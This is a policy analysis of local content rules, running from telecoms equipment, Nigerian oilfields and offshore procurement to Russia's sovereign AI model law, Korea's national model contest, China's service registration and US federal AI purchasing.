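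Few products disappeared from Brazil, because foreign companies could assemble them there or pay the higher tax. Foxconn began assembling iPhones near São Paulo, and Ericsson, which already had a Brazilian factory, supplied 4G equipment. Most parts still came from abroad. Brazil's imports of electrical and electronic goods exceeded its exports by more than $30 billion in 2013, according to the industry association Abinee. That figure covers far more than telecoms, but it is consistent with the Indonesian pattern of local assembly and foreign components.

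The European Union challenged the tax schemes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2013 (case DS472), and Japan followed with a parallel complaint. The spectrum conditions were not part of the dispute. A panel ruled against Brazil in 2017, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the main findings in December 2018 but narrowed some of them. Brazil was taxing imported equipment more heavily than equivalent domestic equipment, which WTO rules forbid.

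The Appellate Body found that a government may in principle reserve a subsidy for companies that carry out certain production steps at home, but may not make the subsidy depend on using domestic goods in place of imported ones. Some of Brazil's required steps broke this rule because they called for components that companies had themselves made in Brazil under the scheme. By analogy, a subsidy for training an AI model in the country would be easier to defend than one that also required domestic chips.

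Brazil also argued that its tax break for digital television equipment protected public morals because it helped poorer people get access to information. The panel accepted the aim but found that Brazil could have pursued it without discriminating against imports. From 2020, Brazil replaced the main tax reductions with credits linked to research spending. There appears to be no published comparison of the security of the Brazilian-assembled equipment and the imports it displaced. The difference was probably slight where the same company supplied the same design and software.

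### India's preference for domestic telecoms equipment

India is the clearest example of a rule that changed the technology itself. Its procurement preference, described earlier, applies to the state-owned operator BSNL. In 2020 BSNL cancelled a tender for 4G equipment after Indian manufacturers complained that the terms shut them out. The government also told BSNL not to use Chinese equipment in the upgrade. BSNL turned to an Indian consortium led by Tata Consultancy Services. Tejas Networks supplied the radio equipment, and C-DOT, a government research centre, supplied the core, the software that manages calls and data.

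The consortium first had to develop and prove much of this system. BSNL launched it nationally in September 2025, with more than 90,000 sites, nine years after the private operator Jio started its own 4G service. BSNL's share of mobile subscribers fell from about 10% in early 2020 to about 8%. The local content preference is only part of the reason, since BSNL was already short of money and losing customers before 2020.

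The customers who left mostly joined private operators, whose networks use equipment from foreign suppliers such as Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia. For some years, a rule meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology helped move users onto it. The same could happen if a ministry limits its staff to a domestic AI model and they use a foreign chatbot on their own phones.

Unlike Indonesia and Brazil, India gained domestic firms that can build and repair a complete mobile network. It is unknown whether the Indian system is more secure than foreign alternatives. India requires security certification for some telecoms equipment, but nobody appears to have published test results comparing the system with its rivals. Britain ran a dedicated centre to inspect Huawei's equipment and regularly published findings about the company's code, which governments rarely do.

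### What trade law allows

The WTO's basic rule on goods, national treatment, requires a government to treat an imported product no worse than a similar domestic one once it has entered the country. The WTO's agreement on investment measures specifically prohibits requirements to buy domestic products. According to Limenta and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity of Indonesia's LCRs*, calling a scheme voluntary does not make it compliant if some advantage depends on using domestic goods. They consider several of Indonesia's rules open to challenge.

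The United States, the European Union and others have complained about the 4G phone rule in a WTO committee since 2015. Limenta and Ing record Indonesia's defence that its local content measures are voluntary or apply to government purchasing, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that keeps phones out of private shops. Yet no member appears to have brought a formal case against the rule, and pressure from American tariffs eventually produced a concession.

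The exemption for American firms could itself break WTO law. A member that gives one country's goods an advantage must normally give the same treatment to the same goods from every other member, unless the advantage is part of a genuine free trade agreement. A country whose phones still had to meet the 35% minimum would have grounds to complain.

Government purchasing is the widest exception. National treatment does not apply to goods that a government buys for its own use and not for resale. Some WTO members have accepted stricter duties under a separate procurement agreement, but Indonesia, India and Brazil have not joined it. India could therefore favour domestic equipment for BSNL with less legal risk than imposing the same rule on private operators. In 2012 it planned to extend the rule to private operators on security grounds, but it shelved the plan in 2013 after foreign governments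 and companies objected.

The exception for government procurement is narrow. The Canadian province of Ontario bought renewable electricity on condition that the generating equipment was partly local. The Appellate Body rejected the procurement defence in 2013 because the government was buying electricity, while the rule discriminated against equipment. India lost a similar case over solar cells in 2016. By the same reasoning, a health ministry that buys a chatbot service but requires it to run on domestic chips might not be able to rely on the exception, since it is not buying the chips.

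A separate exception lets a government take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but for ordinary commercial goods it applies only in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. A general worry that a foreign supplier might withdraw would probably not be enough. No panel has yet decided how the exception applies to AI.

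Many AI products are services, which come under a different WTO agreement. That agreement requires a government to give national treatment only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any limits it wrote in. A local content rule for chips therefore faces a general prohibition, while a rule that favours domestic chatbots may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. Enforcement is also weak because the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can usually block the result by appealing.

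## What did they do in oil, gas and mining, and to pollution and accidents?

Nigeria's spill agency logged more than 11,000 oil spills during a decade in which much of the onshore industry passed from foreign to Nigerian companies, so an economist could measure how the change affected pollution as well as output. Nobody appears to have compared the security of Indonesian or Brazilian phones with that of the imports they replaced.

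### Nigeria's oilfields

The Nigerian Oil and Gas Industry Content Development Act of 2010 set minimum Nigerian shares for the goods, services and labour that oil companies buy. It also gave Nigerian firms preference whenever an oil asset changed hands. Rexer writes in *Dirty business*, a World Bank blog post, that after the Act the government was unlikely to approve a sale by a multinational unless the buyer was Nigerian. Local firms' share of the onshore market rose from 6% in 2006 to 40% in 2016.

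*Corruption as a Local Advantage* (Rexer, 2025) covers 314 oilfields. Its output records run from 1998 to 2016, but its estimates use only 2006 to 2016, the years that also have spill records. During that time, 56 fields passed at least partly from a multinational to a Nigerian firm, while 220 stayed with multinationals. In 24 of the 56, the Nigerian firm probably bought a stake and the foreign company kept running the field.

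Like Vadila and Christian in their study of Indonesian trade, Rexer compared changes in the fields that were sold with changes in the other fields over the same years. The main estimates average the effect over all the years after a sale. A second set also allows trends to differ by location. The table gives both sets, from the appendix to *Corruption as a Local Advantage*.

| Change per field per year | Basic estimate | Allowing for location |
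|---|---|---|
| Oil output (million barrels) | +0.88 | +0.94 |
| Spills from sabotage within 15 km | −4.8 | −5.7 |
| Operational spills within 15 km | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Gas flared (billion cubic feet) | +0.59 | +0.44 |
| Deaths in armed conflict within 15 km | −3.0 | −3.2 |

The output gain is about a third of an average field's production. Sabotage, which the study uses to measure theft because gangs usually break into a pipeline to steal from it, fell by 45% in the basic estimate. Operational spills, which mostly come from corrosion and equipment failure, rose by 18%. Flaring, the burning of gas that a company does not capture, rose by an amount equal to 41% to 54% of the average in fields without local participation. At the standard conversion rate, that adds roughly 24,000 to 32,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per field each year.

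Rexer's 2020 draft estimated an output gain of nearly 60% and a 33% fall in theft, so the size of these effects has changed considerably with the data and method, though their direction has not. Sales are not random, and a multinational might sell a field just as its prospects change. However, output and theft followed similar paths in sold and unsold fields before the sales, and nothing changed at the 36 fields where an announced sale stalled or collapsed.

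The rise in operational spills is the least secure of the main results. It is only marginally significant in the basic estimate, and chance could easily explain it after controlling for location. It disappears if the count covers spills within 5 or 10 kilometres of a field instead of 15. However, other methods, designed for sales that happen at different times, show a clear increase of about 1.6 spills a year. The effect is strongest offshore, where wells and platforms are more complex.

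The effects also depended on who took over the fields. At fields run by the state oil company, operational spills rose by 3.9 a year, theft did not fall, and output barely changed. At fields run by private Nigerian firms, output rose by 0.9 million barrels and theft fell by 5.6 incidents, while operational spills rose by a statistically insignificant 0.4. So the usual summary, that local firms produce more but spill more, combines two groups with different records.

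Total spills near the sold fields fell. Each act of sabotage in the data is a recorded spill, so the basic estimate of 4.8 fewer sabotage spills and 1.4 more operational spills a year means 3.4 fewer spills in total. The counts don't measure how much oil escaped, and a burst pipeline can release far more than the 84 barrels of an average sabotage spill. But someone living beside the field would have seen fewer spills overall and more flaring.

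### Why local firms did better on theft and worse on pollution

A drop in oil theft explains much of the output gain. Rexer estimated that each additional theft incident reduces a field's output by about 0.11 million barrels a year. The estimate relies on domestic petrol shortages, which make stolen oil more profitable but don't directly affect a company that exports its crude. At that rate, 5.9 fewer incidents account for 0.65 million barrels, or 70% of the gain, though the margin of error runs from almost none of it to all of it. About a quarter of the extra output was oil that gangs had previously taken, so for the country as a whole the gain was partly a transfer.

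Nigerian firms suffered less theft than multinationals, even though the multinationals were richer and willing to pay for protection. Rexer explains this with a model in which gangs and oil companies both offer bribes to the security forces. In the model, an officer can take the company's money and still let the thieves work, so the company has no reason to pay. The officer will protect the field only if he has his own interest in its output.

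Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang spends 70 to steal oil worth 100 and spills oil worth another 20. It can offer the officer who could guard the field a bribe of up to 30, its whole profit. If guarding costs him 6 and stops all theft, he gives up as much as 36 by protecting the field, and the company saves 120. An officer who receives at least 30% of the company's gain will therefore protect the field, even without a bribe from the company. Making a retired general a shareholder or director is one way to give him such a stake.

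Roughly 30% of local firms had ties to the military elite, while no multinational did. Police and military action against oil theft, counted from Nigerian news reports, doubled after a sale, while action against other crime did not change. Fields whose operator had links to the security forces had 43% less theft, but links to politicians, regulators or traditional chiefs made no clear difference. When a multinational's home country passed an anti-bribery law, theft on its Nigerian fields rose.

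Rexer attributes the extra operational spills to poorer maintenance, but this is his interpretation, since the data contain no maintenance records. The buyers may also have inherited the problem, because the sold fields were older than the others and multinationals had reasons to let pipes decay before leaving. The increase remains after adjusting for age, although in one version of the analysis it could again be due to chance. The causes are also hard to separate in individual cases. Climate Diplomacy describes a long-running spill at a field that the Nigerian company Aiteo bought from Shell in 2015, which Aiteo and regulators blamed on sabotage and residents and environmental groups blamed on defective equipment. It also reports 35% more spills from Nigerian companies than from international ones, but that figure compares groups of companies, not the same fields before and after a sale.

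Local firms reduced theft, which costs them money, but flaring, which mostly harms the neighbours and the climate, increased. This pattern matters beyond oil, because local ownership gave the new operators no stronger reason to prevent harm to other people.

Rexer estimates that the gains from the whole policy were worth at most 2.3% to 5.7% of Nigeria's GDP. Sales have continued since the study's data ended. An opinion article, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025), attributes the continuing exit from land and shallow water to insecurity, oil theft and growing environmental liabilities.

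### Mines around the world

Nigeria has unusually severe oil theft, so its results may not apply elsewhere. *Local and Multinational Comparative Advantage in the Global Mining Industry* (Das, Katovich and Rexer, 2025) uses ownership records for 35,567 commercial mines in 162 countries from 2000 to 2022. Output figures exist for only 6,170 of them, mostly because the rest were not producing. The study tracks each mine as the share owned by domestic companies changes, and controls for national events and changes in the market for each mineral.

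Moving from fully foreign to fully local ownership reduced a mine's output by about 8%. Some "local" owners are subsidiaries of foreign companies, and when Das and colleagues counted these as foreign the loss rose to 14%. This average conceals large differences between countries. With *G* as a score for the quality of a country's government, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation better, the estimate is approximately

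effect of local ownership on output = −4.3% − 8.2% × *G*

The effect is a gain of 8% at *G* = −1.5, the level of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq or Myanmar, and a loss of about 17% at *G* = 1.5. The 8% gain is not statistically significant by itself, but the tendency for local firms to do worse as government improves is significant. The difference widens with time, and twenty years after a first local purchase, output was 27% higher in the poorly governed group of countries and 35% lower in the well-governed group. *The Local Advantage* (Das, Katovich and Rexer, 2026), a newer version of the study, reports the same figures.

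Local ownership also raised fine-particle air pollution within 25 kilometres of producing mines by 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 1.2%, even though the mines produced less. Das and colleagues suggest the cause is dirtier technology or evasion of environmental rules. The increase disappears when idle mines are included, which suggests that production is the source. But this estimate, unlike the one for output, does not control for each country's own yearly trend, so it could reflect local ownership rising in countries whose air was getting dirtier for other reasons.

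Governments often want local ownership for reasons other than output, and the results on those other goals favour it. Economic activity near the mines, estimated from night-time light, rose by about 1%. Farm employment fell and paid work outside farming rose. These gains were larger in badly governed countries.

Katovich and Rexer (2025), in *The global distribution of critical mining impacts*, studied the effects of rising prices for minerals such as lithium, cobalt and copper. A 10% price increase reduced forest cover near mines by 0.3 percentage points on average and by 2 points where local corruption was severe. They found no measurable loss where corruption was low or where the mine's operator came from a well-governed country. An operator's nationality seems to matter partly because it determines which laws still bind the company abroad. A rule that replaces a strictly regulated foreign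 firm with a loosely regulated local one removes that constraint, but replacing a foreign firm from a badly governed country may remove very little.

### Brazil's offshore rules

Brazil's oil rules are closer to a domestic-chip requirement because they concern what the operator buys, whereas the evidence from Nigeria's sales and the world's mines concerns who owns the operation. Between 2005 and 2015, companies bidding for exploration rights had to commit to buying at least a minimum share from Brazilian suppliers, both overall and for dozens of separate items such as hulls, pumps and drilling. Promising a higher share earned points in the auction, so companies had a reason to promise more than those suppliers could deliver.

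A company that fell short of its commitment paid a fine based on the missing amount. Suppose it promised that $600 million of a $1 billion project would be Brazilian, but managed only $450 million. It missed a quarter of its commitment, so the fine was 60% of the missing $150 million, or $90 million. A company that missed more than 65% of its commitment paid a higher rate, up to the whole missing amount. Roughly, a firm would buy Brazilian if the extra cost was below 60%, and pay the fine otherwise. Head and colleagues modelled the same choice for carmakers.

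The programme's largest failure involved drilling rigs. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, arranged to charter 28 rigs from a new company, Sete Brasil, which ordered them from Brazilian shipyards, some of which were also new. Delays, falling oil prices and a bribery scandal involving both companies ended the plan, and Sete Brasil sought protection from its creditors in 2016. Petrobras also moved some of the work on platform hulls from Brazil to Chinese yards. The content rules were one of several causes, because the scandal and the fall in oil prices would have hurt the Brazilian yards anyway.

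In 2016 Brazil's federal audit court faulted the government for running the policy without clear goals or a proper assessment of its costs and benefits. The next year the government stopped awarding auction points for local content and replaced the long item list with a few broad minimums. For offshore projects these were 18% for exploration, 25% for wells, 40% for the undersea systems that collect the oil, and 25% for platforms. The basic fine fell from 60% to 40% of the missing amount, which would have cut the fine in the example to $60 million. In 2018 the regulator let companies move older contracts to the new minimums. It also partly waived the original quota for the first large platform at Libra, a very big deepwater field, after Petrobras argued that meeting it would make the platform far more expensive. The government raised some of the minimums again in 2023.

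Brazil certified in great detail how much of a platform was Brazilian, but this certification did not assess whether the platform was safe. Delays to new platforms could also have kept older equipment in service longer, though no study appears to have tested this.

### What Norway did differently

Norway is the usual example of success. Its 1972 rules required oil companies to use Norwegian suppliers when these were competitive on price, quality and delivery, but set no fixed percentage. A government office reviewed lists of bidders and could ask a company to include a Norwegian one. From the late 1970s the state also favoured licence applicants that did research in Norway with Norwegian institutes. Norway gave up the formal preference in the 1990s, when it joined the European single market through the European Economic Area.

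Norway started with advantages that Brazil's new shipyards lacked, including an experienced shipping and shipbuilding industry and a capable civil service. It also kept foreign companies involved so that Norwegian companies could learn from them. The American company Mobil developed and ran Statfjord, one of the largest fields in the North Sea, and the state company Statoil took over as operator only in 1987, about seven years after production began.

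Norway also set up a regulator, the Petroleum Directorate, in the same year as Statoil and kept the two separate. Even with plentiful money and skilled engineers, the country needed more than a decade to get its oversight working. In March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating rig that housed workers, capsized and killed 123 people after a crack spread from a poor weld in one of its braces. A French yard had built the rig, so Norwegian purchasing did not cause the defect, but Norwegian inspections had not caught it. Reforms in the following years gave the Directorate overall responsibility for supervising safety.

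Norway is only one case, and it differs from most countries that now write content rules in its quality of government. But its supplier preference, technical learning and safety regulator were separate policies. Brazil also had a capable regulator, so a regulator alone does not explain the different outcomes for industry.

### Worker deaths and equipment failures

None of these studies counts workers killed in accidents. The conflict deaths in Rexer's data are killings by armed groups near oilfields, and their decline becomes statistically uncertain when the analysis allows for local events that affect neighbouring fields together. Comparing accident deaths would require each operator's hours worked, because a company with twice the staff would normally have about twice the deaths at the same level of risk.

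Both local and foreign operators have had fatal accidents. In February 2022 the *Trinity Spirit*, an ageing production vessel run by a Nigerian company, exploded off Nigeria with ten people aboard, and only three survived. In 2012 a gas blowout killed two people at a rig drilling for the American company Chevron, also off Nigeria. In Brazil, the 2001 P-36 platform disaster killed 11 workers, and an explosion on the *Cidade de São Mateus* killed nine in 2015. Foreign yards had converted both vessels for production. These cases show that imported equipment and foreign operators can fail badly, but not how often they fail compared with local ones.

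Das and colleagues cite studies of local content and processing rules in Ghana and Indonesia. The studies found more industrial activity but lower tax revenue in Ghana, and more mining jobs in nickel but not in bauxite in Indonesia. These are economic outcomes, and almost all the measured evidence on physical harm comes from studies of ownership changes rather than of such rules.

### What carries over to AI

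When a Nigerian firm buys an oilfield, the operator changes but the oil and most of the equipment stay the same. The nearest AI equivalent is a national company taking over the hosting of a foreign model and running the same weights on its own machines. The Nigerian results suggest checking the new operator's upkeep, such as whether it installs security fixes, maintains the filters and watches for misuse. They also suggest that the gap might be widest for the most complex systems, as it was for offshore oilfields.

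Replacing a foreign model with a domestic one goes further than changing a field's owner. It is more like closing the field and drilling somewhere else, and neither ownership study measures the effect of that. Brazil's platforms are a closer comparison, but the evidence on them covers cost and delay, with little on safety.

Local firms did well in Nigeria because they had military protection from thieves, an advantage that also transfers badly to AI. A well-connected AI company might get more help from the state against hackers, which would protect its users' data too, but it might equally get faster approval and gentler inspection. The 8% output gain in badly governed countries measures how well firms produce under weak institutions, so it is no reason to expect safer local models there.

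The difference between harm to the company and harm to others probably applies to AI too. An AI provider loses money when its service goes down or someone steals its model. If the service gives a patient bad advice, the patient suffers most of the harm, and the provider may never hear of it. Local ownership changes this only if courts, customers or regulators can hold a local provider accountable more easily than a foreign one. They can in some countries, but in others a local provider with friends in government would be harder to hold accountable.

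The largest difference between oil spills and chatbot errors is that spills are easier to see. A spill happens in a particular place on a particular date, and local residents can see the film on the water and report it. In Nigeria, the company, the community and the regulators sign a joint report on the cause. Companies have a reason to blame saboteurs, because they then don't have to pay compensation, so outsiders have checked the reports. Amnesty International examined 1,830 of them and found evidence that 89, or about 5%, gave the wrong cause. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reaches one person, who may not know it is wrong, and the provider holds the record of the conversation.

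If providers report different shares of their failures, the more dangerous model can look safer. Suppose a foreign model fails seriously 200 times a month and its provider detects and reports 90% of the failures, while a local model used equally often fails seriously 300 times and its provider detects and reports half. The public record would list 180 failures for the foreign model and 150 for the local one, and a government that relied on it would conclude that its localization rule had worked.

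Nigeria's spill register, run by a public agency, began in 2006, four years before the content law. Rexer needed those earlier records to compare the sold fields with their own past. For AI, a government would need a similar register of failures in both foreign and local models, started before the rule took effect.

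## Which governments now require home-grown AI models, and which models qualify?

Russia's new AI law sets conditions on a model's ownership, who trained it, where it runs and how it answers. From March 2027 the Russian government can require state bodies to use only models that meet those conditions. South Korea, the United States and France use subsidies and government purchasing, which leave other models on the market. China requires AI services offered to the public to register, which in practice keeps foreign models out.

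### Russia's two approved categories

President Putin signed Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July 2026. An earlier draft would have covered the whole field, including individual rights and the duties of companies that deploy AI, but lawyers and businesses criticised it heavily. The final version deals mainly with "large foundation models" and state support for them (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*).

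The Russian law defines a large foundation model as one that can serve as a basis for other software, handles many kinds of task and has at least one billion parameters. A billion parameters stored at two bytes each take up about 2 gigabytes, so the definition covers models that run on an ordinary laptop. The Russian threshold doesn't distinguish small open models from frontier ones. The European Union sorts models mainly by the computation used to train them, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Russian definition also covers foreign products, and the law firm Firm.One gives ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples alongside Russian models.

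The law creates two statuses within this group, "sovereign" and "national". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), both require the developer to be a Russian legal entity, with more than 50% of its votes controlled by the Russian state or by Russian citizens who hold no other citizenship. The model must produce its answers and store its data in data centres in Russia that belong to a Russian entity. It must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which officials plan to check through laboratory tests.

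The Russian developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. This rules out any derivative of a typical open-weight model. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data, so a Russian company that starts from Qwen cannot reproduce the initial training, which is the largest part of the work.

A national model may contain foreign components if they carry an open-source licence. The Russian developer must determine the model's "essential characteristics", such as its structure, software and adjustable parameters, and the government decides what belongs on that list. The wording matters for companies that retrain Qwen, because retraining changes a model's parameters but usually keeps its structure.

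### What the statuses are for

The law's main provision lets the government name cases in which users may run only sovereign or national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives state information systems as an example. The office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government newspaper, that such models would go first into important parts of critical infrastructure. The law does not ban foreign models for everyone else, so a Russian student can still use DeepSeek.

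Approved developers also get priority for state support and can request government data for training. They can train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible online. These benefits would matter even if the government never closed any sector to other models.

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the provisions on the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a model already in use in a restricted sector on 1 March 2027 can stay in use until 1 September 2032 if its data is processed and stored in Russia.

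That cut-off encourages institutions to install models early. If the government were to restrict state hospitals, one that installed Qwen on its own servers in February 2027 could keep it for five and a half years, while one that waited until April might have to choose an approved model immediately. Like other hosting rules, the condition on data also favours open-weight models, since ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's infrastructure abroad and would not meet it.

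The detailed rules are still drafts. On 27 November 2026 the digital ministry published a package for public comment, which the trade outlet Sostav summarises. An expert body would first assess the model. The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the papers and consult the security agencies. A government commission would make the decision, and approved models would go into a public register. *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026), in the business daily Коммерсантъ, put developers' costs for preparing applications and correcting shortcomings at 498 million roubles. Large banks can absorb such costs more easily than start-ups.

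### Which Russian models could qualify

When Putin signed the law, only one of the leading Russian models, GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber, looked like a candidate for sovereign status. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the models from Yandex, T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the retailer Wildberries and found that all of them were built on Qwen.

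Yandex says in its documentation that it started training from Qwen's weights instead of random ones, and that this took an order of magnitude less time for its Alice model. Developers have to give up that saving for their models to qualify as sovereign.

Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say the architecture is modelled on DeepSeek's, and the latest version adds a Qwen-style attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. GigaChat is still not a derivative model in the sense used in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, because Sber did not start from DeepSeek's weights. It probably meets the sovereign test for the same reason. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks, so the model that seemed most likely to qualify was not the most capable.

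In September 2026 Yandex released the weights of Alice AI Foundation LLM, a base model that CNews, a Russian technology outlet, describes as trained entirely from scratch. Yandex may therefore have a second candidate for sovereign status ready when the rules start, if its ownership passes the voting test.

Models derived from Qwen might not qualify as "national". The August proposals would have required a developer to hold exclusive rights to the model's architecture and to the code for training and running it, though it could use some open-source components. Read literally, this would exclude T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0, whose architecture comes from Alibaba. Sostav reported that market participants estimated about 90% of Russian AI developers could not qualify.

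The November draft looks easier to meet. According to Sostav's summary, the developer must itself control the model's essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, including by changing its functions. Alibaba released the Qwen versions behind these Russian models under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell them, so a Qwen derivative could plausibly pass. State buyers may have two or three approved models if the final decree follows the August wording, while the November wording could admit most of the current leading models.

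Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, argued that the law would entrench Sberbank and Yandex and that it ignored security. The second criticism is slightly overstated, because developers of approved models must take measures to keep them secure, set rules for their operation and document their limits. But the authorities have not yet set penalties for failing to do so, and developers of other models do not have these duties.

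### What Korea counts as "from scratch"

South Korea has no law requiring national models. Its science ministry runs a contest that gives teams computing power and other support to build them, and the losers can go on selling their models. When it opened the contest in 2025, the ministry asked for models that the teams had themselves designed and pre-trained (first trained on a very large body of text), not fine-tuned versions of foreign ones.

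Five teams started, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated NC AI because its score was too low. It also eliminated Naver, whose score was high enough to advance, because it ruled that Naver's model was not independent.

The problem was Naver's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can process. Naver had taken the encoder and its trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and left the weights almost unchanged. The company confirmed this but said it chose the encoder because it was proven and compatible, and that the core language model was its own.

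The ministry let teams learn from open-source designs but required them, at minimum, to reset the weights and do the training themselves. Naver would very probably have passed a test based on share of cost or parameters, because the encoder was a small part of its model, which had about 32 billion parameters. Korea's rule was closer to the one for Canadian steel, which requires one critical step to happen in the country.

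It is hard to check whether a team has really done this. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, accused Upstage of building its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. He had compared some of the two models' weights using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other, and found values of about 0.99.

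A high cosine similarity can mean very little for some weights. Upstage's accuser compared weights from small layers that rescale signals inside the model, and these tend to sit close to a common positive value in any model. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though their numbers do not rise and fall together (their correlation is −0.5). Upstage showed outside experts its training logs and saved intermediate versions of its model the next day, and its accuser apologised. The similarity reported for Naver's encoder was also above 0.99, but Naver confirmed that it had used Qwen's weights.

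Training records are therefore better evidence of a model's origin than a comparison of finished weights, although getting them requires the developer's cooperation. Neither is conclusive in every case. For example, a company could start from random weights and train on answers written by a foreign model, and nothing in the weights would prove it.

### Why Korea dropped its highest-scoring model

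To fill the gap left by the two eliminations, the ministry held an extra selection round and admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies. Critics objected that the ministry had changed its own rules. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif as well, although its Motif 3 had the best benchmark result of the four remaining models.

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability, while Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Motif ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to the ministry's account in Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. But benchmarks made up only 40 of the contest's 100 points, while expert assessments made up 35 and user evaluations 25.

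Motif complained that the formula had shrunk its lead. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a score out of 100 converts to that scale by multiplying by a quarter:

Motif's lead over LG = 25 × (47 − 31) / 100 = 4 points

The gap between the best and worst teams was 5 points in the user evaluation and 2.4 in the expert one. A team could therefore win the benchmark by a wide margin and still lose that lead in the user and expert evaluations. The ministry said that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application, and that the participating companies had agreed to the criteria in advance.

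Motif asked for the detailed scores and for confirmation that users had tested the models without knowing who made them. The concern is reasonable because people may rate a familiar brand more generously. The ministry published only averages and the highest scores, partly to avoid harming the companies, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). Without the individual scores, outsiders cannot tell how much of Motif's defeat was due to its model and how much to its name. Motif said it was not trying to get back into the contest.

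The published weights had no separate category for safety. Safety still counted to some extent, because the ministry praised LG's model, which had the lowest benchmark score, for reliability and risk management. The contest could in principle favour a less capable model that fails less often, but the published figures do not show how large that advantage would be.

The contest influences which models people use by giving teams support and visibility. The three remaining teams share about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Upstage has connected its model to the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom already sells its own at scale. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the project is meant to expand AI use in industry and the public sector. If ministries later give the winners preference in tenders, the independence test will help decide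 which model a Korean official uses, and Naver's exclusion will put it at a disadvantage in those tenders as well as denying it the processors.

That outcome is uncertain. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for frontier models a month later. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public institutions to choose a frontier model over the national one if the second programme succeeds (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

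### China's registration of public services

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, do not require models to be Chinese. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies and research institutes that use a model only internally do not have to file, so a Chinese factory may run Meta's Llama for its own engineers.

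A technical document issued in early 2024 describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A provider building on someone else's model was told to use one that had already completed filing.

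That last condition matters most for foreign companies. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, and press reports found no model from a major Western developer among them. American companies also choose to stay out. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who had been using its models anyway.

Foreign device makers have responded by selling the same devices in China with different AI models. Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones used Baidu's Ernie for some AI features in China and Google's Gemini elsewhere. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 without a Chinese version. That November, a senior Chinese official told the Financial Times that foreign companies would face a long and difficult process if they brought their own models, and a much simpler one if they worked with approved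 Chinese firms.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba as a partner for iPhones in China. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the Chinese regulator was still holding up approval and linked the delay to the trade war. Indonesia eventually allowed in the same iPhone 16 it had refused. China allows the phone in but changes its assistant, so iPhone owners in Shanghai and Singapore can get different answers to the same medical question.

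China's test of "local" is therefore mostly practical. Registration depends on how a model answers and on the regulator's discretion, and a foreign provider would also need a Chinese legal presence and licences that restrict foreign ownership. Because the assessment covers hazards as well as political content, China's regime is also the only one of the five that has made many providers test their models before release. Those tests do not check whether a model gives accurate medical advice or resists hackers.

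### American AI in federal purchasing

The United States lets anyone sell a model to the public but favors American models in federal purchasing. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as the law allowed. The instruction applies to new tenders from October 2025, but it sets no minimum share of domestic content and gives no rule for derivative models.

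Low prices have probably done as much as the instruction to steer agencies toward American models. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer agencies a year of access for $1, and Google and xAI soon made similar offers for less. A federal office that wants a chatbot can get a leading American one for almost nothing, so it has little reason to look at a foreign model.

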